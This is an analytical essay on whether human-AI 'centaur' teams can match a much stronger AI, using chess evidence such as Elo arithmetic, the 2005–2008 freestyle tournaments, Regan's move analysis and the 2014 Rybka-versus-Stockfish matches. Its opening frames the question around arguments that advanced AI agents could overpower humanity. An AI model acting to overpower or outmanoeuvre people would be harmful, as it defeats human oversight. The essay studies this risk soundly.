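# Human-AI teams against a much stronger AI

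## What would it mean for a human with an AI to level the contest?

A human-AI team is a person and one or more AI systems working on the same task. Researchers have studied such teams in clinical medicine, software engineering, chess and other fields, mostly to find out whether people do better with the AI than without it. When a person competes against a much stronger AI, the question becomes how much of the gap between them an AI helper can close.

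A common argument about the dangers of advanced AI holds that AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps by themselves) could become capable enough to overpower humanity. The researcher Katja Grace has argued that these agents should be compared with people who have AI tools, since people will have AI too. If people with tools keep pace with the agents, the argument for disaster is somewhat weaker.

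Chess lets us pose the question precisely, because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and computers have long been stronger than people. Stockfish is one of the strongest chess engines, as chess-playing programs are called. It tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and scores the resulting positions. It picks the move that leads to the best position it can reach against the best replies, then repeats the search one half-move deeper. The number of possible positions grows too fast for a complete search, so the engine discards most lines of play early. According to an estimate in the Stockfish documentation, version 15.1, searching 50 half-moves deep, considers about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each step. As a result, it sometimes overlooks a short forced checkmate that an exhaustive search would have found sooner. Even a very strong engine therefore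 makes some errors that a partner could correct if they spotted them.

A centaur is a team of a human and one or more engines in which the human makes the final decision. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced this kind of play in 1998 as advanced chess, with a single player on each side consulting an engine. Freestyle chess came later and allows any help, so humans, engines and teams of both may enter. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, treats the two formats as different designs: in advanced chess the engine extends one player's analysis, while a freestyle team coordinates several engines and people. In either format, an engine such as Stockfish supplies a preferred move and an evaluation but no reasons for either, so the human has little basis for the final decision.

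### Augmentation, synergy and levelling

Let H be the strength of the human alone, T that of the human's tool alone, O that of the opponent and C that of the team. Augmentation means the team is stronger than the human alone (C > H). Synergy means the team is stronger than either member alone (C > max(H, T)). Levelling the contest means the team is about as strong as the opponent (C ≈ O), so each side can expect about half the points.

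Ciancarini and Pareschi express the gains from augmentation and synergy as differences, which in the symbols used here are C − H and C − max(H, T), respectively. A team can be stronger than the unaided human but weaker than the machine alone, so C − H can be positive when C − max(H, T) is negative. Of the 84 groups of chess studies in their survey, only seven evaluated synergy.

Experiments outside chess show that the distinction matters in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experimental studies and found that the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the human and the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later analysis of generative AI, used an almost entirely different set of studies and found the same pattern. Teams scored about half a standard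 deviation above people working alone, and about a third of a standard deviation below the better of the human and the AI alone. The second figure comes from a small part of the data, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

Neither augmentation nor synergy compares the team with an opponent, so levelling needs its own definition. Suppose that, on a single scale of strength, the human is rated 1800, the tool 3000, the team 3050 and the opponent 3400. Augmentation is 1,250 points, and there is some synergy because the team is 50 points better than its tool, but the team is still 350 points behind the opponent. Levelling can also happen without synergy. If the same human has a tool rated 3400 and makes its play slightly worse, so that the team is rated 3390, the contest is about level even though the tool would be stronger alone.

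### Measuring the gap

What a deficit of 350 points means depends on the scale. Chess uses the Elo rating, a number for playing strength named after the physicist Arpad Elo, from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players. The expected score is the average number of points per game that a player should take, with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If the opponent leads by D points, the weaker side's expected score is

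E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a lead of 400 points, the exponent is 1, so the denominator is 11 and the expected score is 1/11, or about 0.09. The term 10^(D/400) is the ratio of the opponent's expected score to the weaker side's, and each additional 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) uses a printed table instead of the formula, and the two agree closely over most of the range.

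| Opponent's lead | Ratio of expected scores | E by the formula | E in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The team in the example is 350 points behind, so it can expect to score about 12 points in 100 games and to lose nearly every match. Without the tool, the human would be 1,600 points behind and could expect about one point in 10,000 games.

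The curve also explains how a tool can close much of a rating gap while adding few points to a team's score. Cutting an 800-point rating deficit to 400 raises the team's expected score over 100 games from 1 point to 9. Eliminating the remaining deficit adds another 41. The threshold for a level contest is a matter of choice, but if an expected score of 0.45 per game counts as level, the opponent can have a lead of about 35 rating points.

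An expected score is also different from a chance of winning, because it counts a draw as half a win. Strong engines draw almost all their games against each other from balanced positions. The Stockfish documentation describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing win for the first engine. The losing engine still scored 41.5 points out of 100, which the formula converts into a deficit of only 60 rating points. A centaur that drew every game would meet the definition of levelling without winning any. Whether that is good enough depends on what a draw would mean in the conflict one has in mind, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

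Ratings are also meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. Lichess, an online chess server, says ratings serve only to compare players within one pool, and according to ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, engine ratings rest purely on games between computers. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), an update from a group that tests engines against one another, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on the list for one chess variant and 3829 on the list for another. Putting those two figures into the formula would give Stockfish an expected score of 0.18 against itself. The gaps between engines within each list are much steadier. Reckless, a rival engine, is 8 points above Stockfish on one list and 7 points below it on the other.

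So the 1,211-point difference between the engine's rating of 4093 and Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882 does not measure the engine's lead. Centaurs have had yet another scale, a separate list compiled by the server Infinity Chess, on which the top rating for 2005 to 2013 was 2755. Comparing that directly with Carlsen's rating would make the best centaur seem weaker than Carlsen without a computer.

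Even within one pool, the formula is crude for large rating gaps. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* calls it a close approximation to the official tables, but the current table gives the stronger player a full score for any lead above 735 points, where the formula still gives the weaker player about 1.4 points in 100 games. No rating difference can be calculated from a perfect score, so FIDE enters a notional 800. When FIDE adjusts the rating of a player below 2650, it also counts any gap above 400 as 400. Until October 2025, this rule applied to stronger players too. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) describes how Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points by winning eleven games against opponents rated no higher than 2250. The rule credited him with 0.8 points per win, as if each opponent had been only 400 points weaker.

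These conventions exist because lopsided games carry very little information. The Stockfish documentation describes rating the engine on a human scale as almost impossible for the same reason, because a human would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. Elo is safest here for comparing the human's engine, T, with the opposing engine, O, when both have played in the same pool. It is usually enough to know that H is far below both.

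### How good is the human's tool?

Giving a person "an AI of their own" can mean different things, and what the person has to contribute depends mainly on how T compares with O.

If the tool is as strong as the opponent, it levels the contest by itself, because the human could play the tool's first choice on every move and expect half the points. The team doesn't need synergy, only a human who does no harm. That is harder than it sounds, because a person in charge of a decision tends to want to make it. An override, in which the human rejects the tool's first choice and plays something else, helps only when the human's move is better. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a much weaker human as an "asymmetric error channel", with few opportunities to improve the machine's choice and plenty to degrade it. If a player's overrides lower the team's strength by 100 points, the expected score falls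 from 0.50 to 0.36.

Stockfish can list its second and third choices as well as its first, but according to its documentation, this weakens the best move it finds because the extra lines take up computing effort. Hardware and thinking time also matter, so owning a copy of the opponent's program does not guarantee equality, and a copy on a slower computer counts as a weaker tool.

With a weaker tool, the human must supply the whole difference between T and O. If the tool is 200 rating points behind and the human follows it faithfully, the team can expect to lose, scoring 24 points from 100 games. Levelling the contest requires C − T to equal O − T, so the human has to add 200 rating points to a player that is already far better than they are. This requires synergy, and a small amount is not enough. A human who adds 50 rating points raises the team's expected score only from 24 to 30.

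The tool's evaluations may also mislead the human. Stockfish scales them so that an advantage of 1.0 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Against a stronger one, the same number probably overstates the human's chances, and the human has no obvious way to tell by how much.

The experiments give some reason for pessimism about teams whose AI is weaker than their opponent. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining humans with AI led to gains when the human was better than the AI and losses when the AI was better than the human. Someone facing an AI far beyond human ability will often be using an AI that is also better than they are, which is the condition in which combinations lost. However, these results were averages over very different tasks, and a standardised difference between groups cannot be converted into Elo points. Matches played in 2014 tested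 the case more directly by giving a strong human player the weaker engine. This case matters most for the argument about AI agents because, if the opponent is the most capable AI in existence, every other tool people could use is weaker.

The human may also have several different tools. The team can then be compared with the best single tool, but a stricter baseline is the tools combined by an automatic rule, such as playing the move that most of them rank first. Only the team's gain over that rule is due to the human. Ciancarini and Pareschi report Kasparov's view that in freestyle chess, skilful handling of several engines could make up for weaker chess ability, so the human's work shifts from finding moves to deciding which engine to trust.

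Choosing among moves proposed by several engines can make a team stronger than any one of those engines, but only if they make their mistakes in different positions. A human who only selects can never play a move that none of the engines proposed, so when the opponent sees something they all miss, the human has to find it alone. The opponent could also consult several engines of its own.

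## What did humans add to chess engines, and for how long?

Chess has the longest record of humans and engines playing as teams. It starts in June 1998, when Garry Kasparov played six games of advanced chess against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before the match. He attributed the difference to the engines, which caught both players' tactical errors and so cancelled his advantage in calculation.

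Ten games are too few to show how much the gap between the two men shrank, and Kasparov admitted that they had little time to consult their computers. No engine played without a human partner at León, so nobody could tell whether either team was stronger than Fritz alone. That comparison became possible only in later tournaments that admitted engines as well as people.

### The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008

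The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008. They are known as the PAL/CSS events, after the sponsor and the German computer-chess magazine that ran them. Anyone could enter over the internet, and some entrants simply let an engine play.

The largest machines in the first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, in June 2005, were two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors. Both were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The engine Dieb Fritz, playing without human help, got further before a grandmaster with a less powerful computer "completely outclassed" it (ChessBase, *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*).

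A team called ZackS won the tournament, and many spectators suspected that Kasparov was behind it. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the team as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had his own computers and a second strong player.

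Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs and mainly two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they picked usually no more than three candidates, from their own experience or from moves on which the engines agreed. They then analysed different lines separately, and when one of them found something strong, they compared the engines' evaluations of it. They had also studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position and prepared their openings thoroughly. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games on the server.

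At one point in that game, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The pair moved their queen instead, because they thought it would force Dobrov to misplace his. Four moves later, Fritz 8 still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but the pair went on to win. Overriding the engines seems to have worked, although this account comes from the winners themselves.

Kasparov famously concluded from this tournament that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. By process he meant how the amateurs directed their computers to look deeply into particular positions.

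One tournament is weak evidence for such a general claim. If two equal teams draw half their games, each has about a 36% chance of scoring at least 2.5 points in a four-game match. ZackS also had to get through the qualifying and knock-out rounds, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the team never won again. ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* reports that in the second event, Stephen let the engine Shredder 9 play by itself and missed the final. ZackS reached the final of the fifth event and, according to Nickel's *Freestyle Chess*, chased the eventual winner, Dagh Nielsen of Denmark, until the second-last round. This record suggests that the team was skilled, but not much better than other good teams.

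### Did centaurs always come first?

Centaurs did not clearly win every one of these tournaments, though people who cite them sometimes imply that they did. The winner of the second event, in 2006, was Zor_champ, the Hydra machine, by then running on 64 processors. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who also played in these events, reports the placings in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, came second playing as a team with his program, and Rybka playing unassisted came third. Nickel does not say whether anyone overruled Hydra during the games, so the winner may have been a centaur in some sense, but the machine was clearly the main part of it.

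An unassisted engine, a copy of Rybka on a single Pentium processor, had also won the preliminary stage of the same event, according to Nickel's *Freestyle tournament*. The organisers then raised the thinking time from 45 minutes per player to 60, and the bonus for each move from 5 seconds to 15, to give the humans a more constructive role. Nickel's *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion* reports that three unassisted Rybkas and the Hydra entry all failed to get through the tie-breaks for the final of the third event. So the centaurs' advantage depended partly on how long they had to think.

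In the sixth event, in 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came sixth in the final, which Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

Nickel later gave a plausible reason why engines did better in qualifying than in finals. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) says that results across the whole series had favoured centaurs, and more so in round-robin tournaments than in open ones, where players learn their next opponent at short notice. A centaur who knows the opponent in advance can prepare an opening against them, so part of the human contribution took place before the game began.

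Almost none of this evidence tests teams whose engine was weaker than the opponent's. Any entrant could buy Fritz or Shredder, and good teams ran several engines at once. Rajlich, who won two of the eight events, had written one of the strongest engines in the world. Most teams' engines were already about as strong as the opposition, so the human had to add only a little.

Hydra's defeats in 2005 come closest to an exception. Kasparov wrote that it was no match for a strong human player with a relatively weak laptop. But strong humans were not yet far behind the machines. Kasparov had drawn matches against two leading programs in 2003, and Nickel, who had played Hydra by correspondence, thought it misjudged quiet positions however long it calculated. The human partner still knew enough about chess to correct some of the engine's decisions, but someone facing a much stronger AI would lack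 that knowledge.

### What the human did during a game

Nickel listed six ways a human could usefully influence an engine's analysis. The human can allot less time to plainly forced moves than to critical decisions, and can deepen the analysis of critical lines by entering the moves and restarting the search from the resulting position. The human can also choose whether the engine examines one line or several, compare different programs, choose between moves that an engine rates as equal, and apply knowledge of chess structures, such as which pawn formations will favour one side much later in the game.

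Restarting the search works because engines discard most lines early. In an example from Nickel's report on a 2014 tournament, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but it depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. Several engines rated the check as a draw. In tests afterwards, Houdini 4 needed 80 minutes on a four-core PC to rank the check first, and Stockfish needed three minutes. When the testers entered the first few moves of the line by hand, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute.

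Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move and missed the win because, in Nickel's view, he trusted his engines too much. His opponent had seen it because he was running a different engine, Komodo, which had found the check. Comparing engines or following the line a little further would have gained Günes half a point. He could improve on his engines only because they were wrong, and he had to suspect this within a few minutes.

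The human also puts the team at a disadvantage, even when their judgement is sound. According to Nickel, centaurs need more time to operate the software, and they make mistakes in operating it or interpreting its output. An engine playing alone answers at once while it follows its stored openings, so it builds up spare time from the bonus for each move. It also analyses during the opponent's turn and can reply immediately if the opponent plays the expected move. There is synergy only if the centaur's better decisions more than make up for these disadvantages.

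### Did centaurs play better moves?

Tournament victories depend on pairings and luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) compares 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 by engines from the same years. Each PAL/CSS performance is one entrant's play in one tournament, with at least 100 moves to analyse. Of the engine performances, 425 came from international computer competitions and 424 from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines. Regan evaluated every position with Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, at a search depth of 19 half-moves.

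Regan first ranked all the performances by how often the player's move matched Stockfish's first choice. Freestyle entrants took far more than half of the top places, although the two groups were almost equal in size and would have each taken about half if they were equally good.

| Top places, by agreement with Stockfish 4 | Freestyle | Expected if the groups were equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 |
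| 50 | 42 | 25 |
| 100 | 85 | 50 |

He also ranked them by average error, which is how much each move gave away on average by Stockfish's evaluation. On this measure, and on a version that gives errors less weight when one side is already ahead, freestyle did "not quite break even" because the engines in the CEGT matches did so well. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while most freestyle events allowed 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move, so extra thinking time may account for part of their success.

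The two kinds of measure can give different results because agreement doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. A team that usually finds the best move but occasionally blunders will score well on agreement but badly on average error. This would fit Nickel's description of centaurs as usually showing good judgement, with occasional human slips, but Regan did not test this explanation.

Using an engine as the judge is also a problem, because if a centaur found a better move than Stockfish's, the analysis would count it as a mismatch and probably as an error. Stockfish rarely took more than 20 seconds per move on a single processor thread, much less time than the players had. Regan argued that even a limited judge can detect differences in overall quality, which seems reasonable for averages over hundreds of moves. An earlier version of his study had a worse problem, because its judge was Rybka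 3 and many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. He changed to Stockfish so that teams wouldn't score higher just for playing like the engine they had used.

The top 100 places also reflect the best freestyle teams more than typical ones. With those limits, the study supports the modest claim that between 2005 and 2008 the best centaurs chose moves that a much later engine would rate as good more often than engines of the time did, but did not clearly lose less per move.

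When Regan added engines from the next five years, the old freestyle teams kept their lead on agreement and moved towards parity on the error measures. The comparison favoured the newer engines, which had five more years of development.

### Which human skills still mattered?

Any human contribution might have been ordinary chess skill or something else. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, separated these by following the same people across different kinds of tournament. They identified 112 players who had entered centaur or engine events and also collected their ordinary games, for the years 2000 to 2017. In engine events, the program plays by itself, but a person selects it, adjusts its settings and prepares its stored openings.

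The main analysis estimated how each player's rating and other characteristics changed the chances of a win, a draw or a loss in 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. In conventional games, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation) made a player about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, a player's rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a slight effect on avoiding losses.

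A player's results in earlier centaur events did predict success. Results one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning a centaur game by about 8 percentage points. Players who had done better in earlier engine events also lost fewer engine games. Those who had used a greater variety of engines lost fewer centaur games, which fits ZackS's emphasis on knowing how each engine tends to play. The number of centaur games a person had played made no difference, so practice alone does not seem to explain the skill.

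The strength of a player's engine did not predict results either, but the players had similar engines because the best programs were free or cheap and available to everyone. The result therefore doesn't show that a person with a clearly inferior engine would do just as well.

There are too few engine games to support much of a conclusion. About 77% of them were draws, leaving roughly 28 decisive games. By comparison, 54% of centaur games and 39% of conventional games were draws. The main model also has no variable for hardware speed. Someone with an unusually fast computer would tend to win event after event, and those wins would look like human skill in the analysis.

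Using these results as evidence of synergy has a more basic problem. The study shows that some people ran a centaur better than others did, but the better ones may have improved on their engine's choices or only spoiled fewer of them. Games between centaurs can't distinguish the two, so we need games between centaurs and engines.

### How did the advantage shrink?

The economist Tyler Cowen drew on Regan's data for *Average Is Over* (2013), which used freestyle chess as a model of how people might work with machines. By the time Regan published his analysis, Cowen already had doubts about centaurs. He acknowledged in 2013 that it was becoming difficult to see any major advantage for them over engines alone, and thought it unlikely that such an advantage would last much longer.

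In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, thirty invited players met in a round robin on the server Infinity Chess, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they could play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Nickel, who directed the tournament, published the results of the games between centaurs and automatic engines after 18 of the 29 rounds.

| Centaurs' games against engines | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score per game |
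|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 0.56 |
| Centaur had White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Centaur had Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Against Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Against the private engine Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Against Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Against Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.56 corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. But the centaurs played White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. Giving both colours equal weight reduces the lead to about 31 points. With only 96 games, the uncertainty is nearly as large as the lead, so the true lead could plausibly have been close to zero or around twice as high.

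Nickel concluded that the centaurs gained mainly by exploiting an advantage from the opening, and that without one their superiority almost vanished. By his account, preparation had also mattered in the earlier tournaments. Little in the results suggests that the humans were still steadily improving the engines' decisions in the middle of the game.

The centaurs only broke even against Cryptic, which its two users ran on 16 or 20 processor cores. Cryptic may have been a better engine, but we would also expect this result if faster hardware could replace whatever the human was adding. Some centaurs had powerful machines too, so the 31 points may partly reflect differences in equipment.

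A gain of 31 rating points is small compared with the gaps that matter when a team's engine is weaker than its opponent. With that much help, a team whose engine is rated 200 points below the opponent could still expect to score only 0.27 points per game.

In 2017 Infinity Chess held another freestyle tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, with $20,000 in prizes. An engine called Zor finished first, and the best centaur, who played as Thomas A. Anderson, came third. The result ended the impression that a good human partner was needed to win. But a single tournament can't establish that centaurs had become weaker than engines, just as ZackS's victory hadn't established that they were stronger.

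### Had the human become a liability?

The writer Gwern argued in a 2018 comment, reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), that the centaur era in chess had lasted barely a decade and that the human was bound to become a "net liability" as engines improved. He thought the era would have been even shorter if research on computer chess had not declined after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, or if the centaur tournaments had continued. He called Kasparov and Cowen irresponsible for presenting the partnership as lasting.

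In 2017 Kasparov was still confident that, with a suitable operator, a human and a machine could outperform the strongest computers. In his book of that year, quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, he accepted that machines will be better than humans at chess for the rest of history. His confidence, as it had been since 2005, was in the process by which the human and machine work together.

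These two positions are closer than they sound, because Kasparov was talking about the best available operator and Gwern about what happens to humans in general as the engine improves. An expert operator can avoid most harm by rarely overriding the engine, but may still slow it down in a freestyle game lasting a few hours. The record up to 2017 is more consistent with the human advantage shrinking to roughly nothing than with a large penalty for having a human on the team.

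But Gwern has the better argument on whether humans add strength, rather than just avoid doing harm. Kasparov's claim is true only if an operator can still improve on the strongest engine under equal conditions. In the last large set of games between centaurs and engines, the centaurs had an edge of a few dozen points at most, and engines have become much stronger since.

In Go, the period when humans were useful partners appears to have been shorter. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, losing the fourth after badly misjudging the position. Gwern allowed that a top professional might have caught such errors and so been a useful partner. By May 2017, when a new version called Master beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, he thought a human would only have held it back. DeepMind then replaced Master with a stronger program,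 AlphaGo Zero. On this reckoning, human partners were useful for a year at best.

The figure is a guess, because Gwern inferred it from how the programs played, without any series of games between human-AI teams and programs alone. The reason Go differed from chess is fairly clear, though. A human is most likely to help while the machine is near human strength and still makes errors that a person can recognise. Chess engines took many years to pass through that range, while Go programs took little more than a year.

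### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines. Players have days for each move, so the time a human needs to operate an engine hardly matters. If humans can still contribute anything, we should expect to see it in correspondence chess. However, the great majority of games between leading players now end in draws.

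Draws are weaker evidence than they seem that the human has become irrelevant and everyone can draw by playing the engine's moves. A chess position has to become quite bad before it is lost, so a player can make many slightly inferior moves and still draw. Two players may therefore differ considerably in skill even if both almost never make a mistake large enough to lose.

Suppose one player makes a losing mistake in 1 game out of 100 and the other in 5 out of 100, and each such mistake decides the game. The better player wins about 5% of their games, loses 1% and draws the rest, for an expected score of 0.52. That is a difference of only 14 Elo points, although the weaker player makes losing mistakes five times as often. Distinguishing this result from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 150 games, each played at several days per move.

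Defenders of the human role can also reply that standard engines are not designed to think for days. Their programmers test them mostly in much faster games, and their rules for discarding lines work well over a few minutes but may not be the best for a week. A person can spend that week directing the search. In the game that Günes failed to win, for example, entering a few moves by hand achieved in half a minute what had otherwise taken Stockfish three minutes. Nickel, whose title comes from correspondence chess, similarly described the purpose of freestyle as exploring a position more deeply than a tournament player could at the board.

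This is a good reason to expect some benefit from an expert operator, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. Günes's position came from 2014, and the engines needed minutes rather than days to correct themselves. Championship games don't measure the benefit either, because both players are assisted humans. A better test would pit a leading correspondence player using an engine against the same engine alone, with equal hardware and the same number of days for each side. It would start from unbalanced openings so that fewer games were drawn.

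The high draw rate in chess helps anyone trying to level a contest with a stronger AI. Small errors rarely lose the game, so a somewhat weaker side can collect nearly half the points. This is largely due to the rules of chess. In a contest where small disadvantages accumulate into defeat, the same difference in skill could leave the weaker side with a much smaller share of the points.

### Where does the human contribution go?

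In their survey, Ciancarini and Pareschi propose a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between tasks where a human-AI team outperforms its stronger member and tasks where that member does at least as well alone. They suggest that the debate over whether centaurs succeeded or failed overlooks how this boundary moves. As engines improve, choosing individual moves shifts to the machine's side, but the human may still be useful in setting objectives, choosing and combining tools, interpreting their output or handling exceptional cases.

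The chess record partly fits this pattern. At León, the players supplied strategic plans and the engine checked them for blunders. ZackS gained more from directing and comparing engines than from its players' own strength at chess, and by 2014 the centaurs' advantage came mostly from the opening. In the engine events that Krakowski and colleagues studied, the human no longer chose moves and only selected and prepared the program. However, Ciancarini and Pareschi developed their proposal after classifying the studies in their survey and did not test it against those studies.

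The idea also becomes harder to test as the human's work gets further from choosing moves. Even Zor had people who built it and entered it in the 2017 tournament, so one could always credit an engine's victory to some human contribution. People can help level a match only if they do this work better than whoever, or whatever, does it for the opponent. In chess, the opposing engine also had a human to choose its settings and prepare its openings. If an AI could do those jobs for itself, the human could add something only in the tasks that remained.

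## Can a human make up for having the weaker engine?

Freestyle chess rarely paired a person with an inferior engine, but two matches in summer 2014 did so deliberately. The organisers, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson, gave a grandmaster a 2008 engine on a laptop of the same age and had him play the latest Stockfish on a powerful desktop.

### Naroditsky and Rybka against Stockfish

The first match took place on 19 July 2014, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, assisted by Rybka 3, rated about 3050, played four games against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. Each side had 45 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. Stockfish had no opening book (a file of prepared first moves), so Naroditsky expected to gain an early advantage. He also hoped that trying out moves on his laptop before playing them would make up for Stockfish's better calculation.

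Naroditsky, playing with Rybka, lost to Stockfish by 3.5 to 0.5. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (2014), he explains that Rybka badly underestimated an important pawn move in the first game and completely missed an attack by Stockfish's kingside pawns. He had seen the attack coming himself. A human could improve on a weaker engine at such a moment, but it gained the team nothing because Naroditsky still needed a defence that worked, and the only engine he could check it with had missed the attack. He accepted much of the blame, since he chose the moves.

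He concluded that he had no chance in tactically complicated positions and avoided them in the second game. Stockfish still beat him, in an endgame that he thought even Bobby Fischer would have agreed to draw by move 40. In the third game he chose an opening that let Stockfish open the centre, and he regretted not playing something quieter. By the fourth game, playing black, he had given up on winning and only wanted to avoid losing every game, which he did by drawing.

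The most helpful human decision seems to have been what kind of game to play. Steady draws would have been enough to level the contest, but quiet play didn't prevent a loss in the second game.

### Nakamura's two games with Rybka

Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played the second match on 23 August in Burlingame, California. He had Rybka's help in only two of the four games, and Klein (2014) reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that he scored a total of half a point in them. He played the other two unaided, with Stockfish starting a pawn short, so they belong to a separate test.

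Nakamura drew the first game comfortably with White. In the second, he seemed to have blocked every line of attack, and a draw was likely under the rule that lets a player claim one after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. On move 115, he advanced a pawn near his own king. This left holes that Stockfish could exploit, and he resigned on move 147.

Klein blamed the loss on Nakamura pressing for more than a draw. Nakamura said he had relied on Rybka, whose analysis indicated that Stockfish was preparing to break through and was already ahead by almost a pawn. If he's right, he wasn't overriding Rybka at the decisive moment.

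Members of a computer-chess forum argued about the move in the thread *Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23* (Halbersma, Blass, Laskos and others, 2014). One thought the game would have been drawn if Nakamura had simply waited. Another posted roughly an hour of analysis by a version of Stockfish from that week, which also ranked the pawn move first. It gave White an advantage of about 0.6 after the pawn move and 0.8 after the best waiting move.

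These evaluations don't prove that White could have broken through if Nakamura had waited. If White couldn't, both engines were wrong about the most important decision of the game, and the team needed a human who trusted his own judgement of blocked positions. Nakamura was a good candidate. Klein's preview of the match, *GM Nakamura Tries to Prove He is No Stockfish*, describes an online game from 2008 in which Nakamura kept the position closed against Rybka and played 271 moves in three minutes. Mao said this game had made him hopeful. But a human who knows that the engine is usually right struggles to recognise the exception, especially after more than a hundred moves.

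### What would Rybka have scored alone?

Together, the two teams scored one point from six games. Mao said the main question was whether humans still added any value to chess engines. To answer it, we need to compare the teams with Rybka playing alone. Neither match included that comparison, but the ratings give a rough substitute.

Rybka's rating deficit of 240 points gives it an expected score of 0.20 per game, or about 1.2 points from six games. The teams scored 1.0, or 0.17 per game, which corresponds to a rating deficit of about 280 points. On these figures, they did slightly worse than Rybka would be expected to do alone.

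An unaided grandmaster rated about 2790, roughly Nakamura's level at the time, would have been 500 rating points behind Stockfish and could expect to score about 0.05 per game, or 0.3 over six games. The teams performed about 220 rating points better than that, and Rybka could account for all of the improvement. They showed a lot of augmentation but no measurable synergy.

Six games are far too few to measure the human contribution precisely. The teams drew two and lost four. If we ignore the small chance of a win, the 95% confidence interval for such teams' draw rate is 4% to 78%. Their true strength could be from about 80 to 660 points below Stockfish's. So the grandmasters might have added as much as 160 points to Rybka's rated strength, or taken away more than 400. Even if we knew exactly what Rybka scored alone, detecting a human contribution of 50 points would take around 100 games.

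The same six games are much better evidence that the teams did not match Stockfish. If they had been equally strong, with 60% of games drawn and the rest split evenly, the teams would have scored one point or less about 1% of the time. We can therefore be fairly confident that they were weaker than Stockfish, even though we don't know whether the human was helping.

#### The effect of the hardware

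The ratings also don't account for a large difference between the computers, which Levinson described in *GM and Rybka vs. Stockfish* (Blass, Taylor, Laskos and others, 2014), another discussion on the same forum. In the first match, Rybka ran on a single core of a late-2008 MacBook, while Stockfish used all eight cores of a recent Mac Pro. Levinson estimated that Stockfish had about 16 times as much computing power. The second match used similar equipment.

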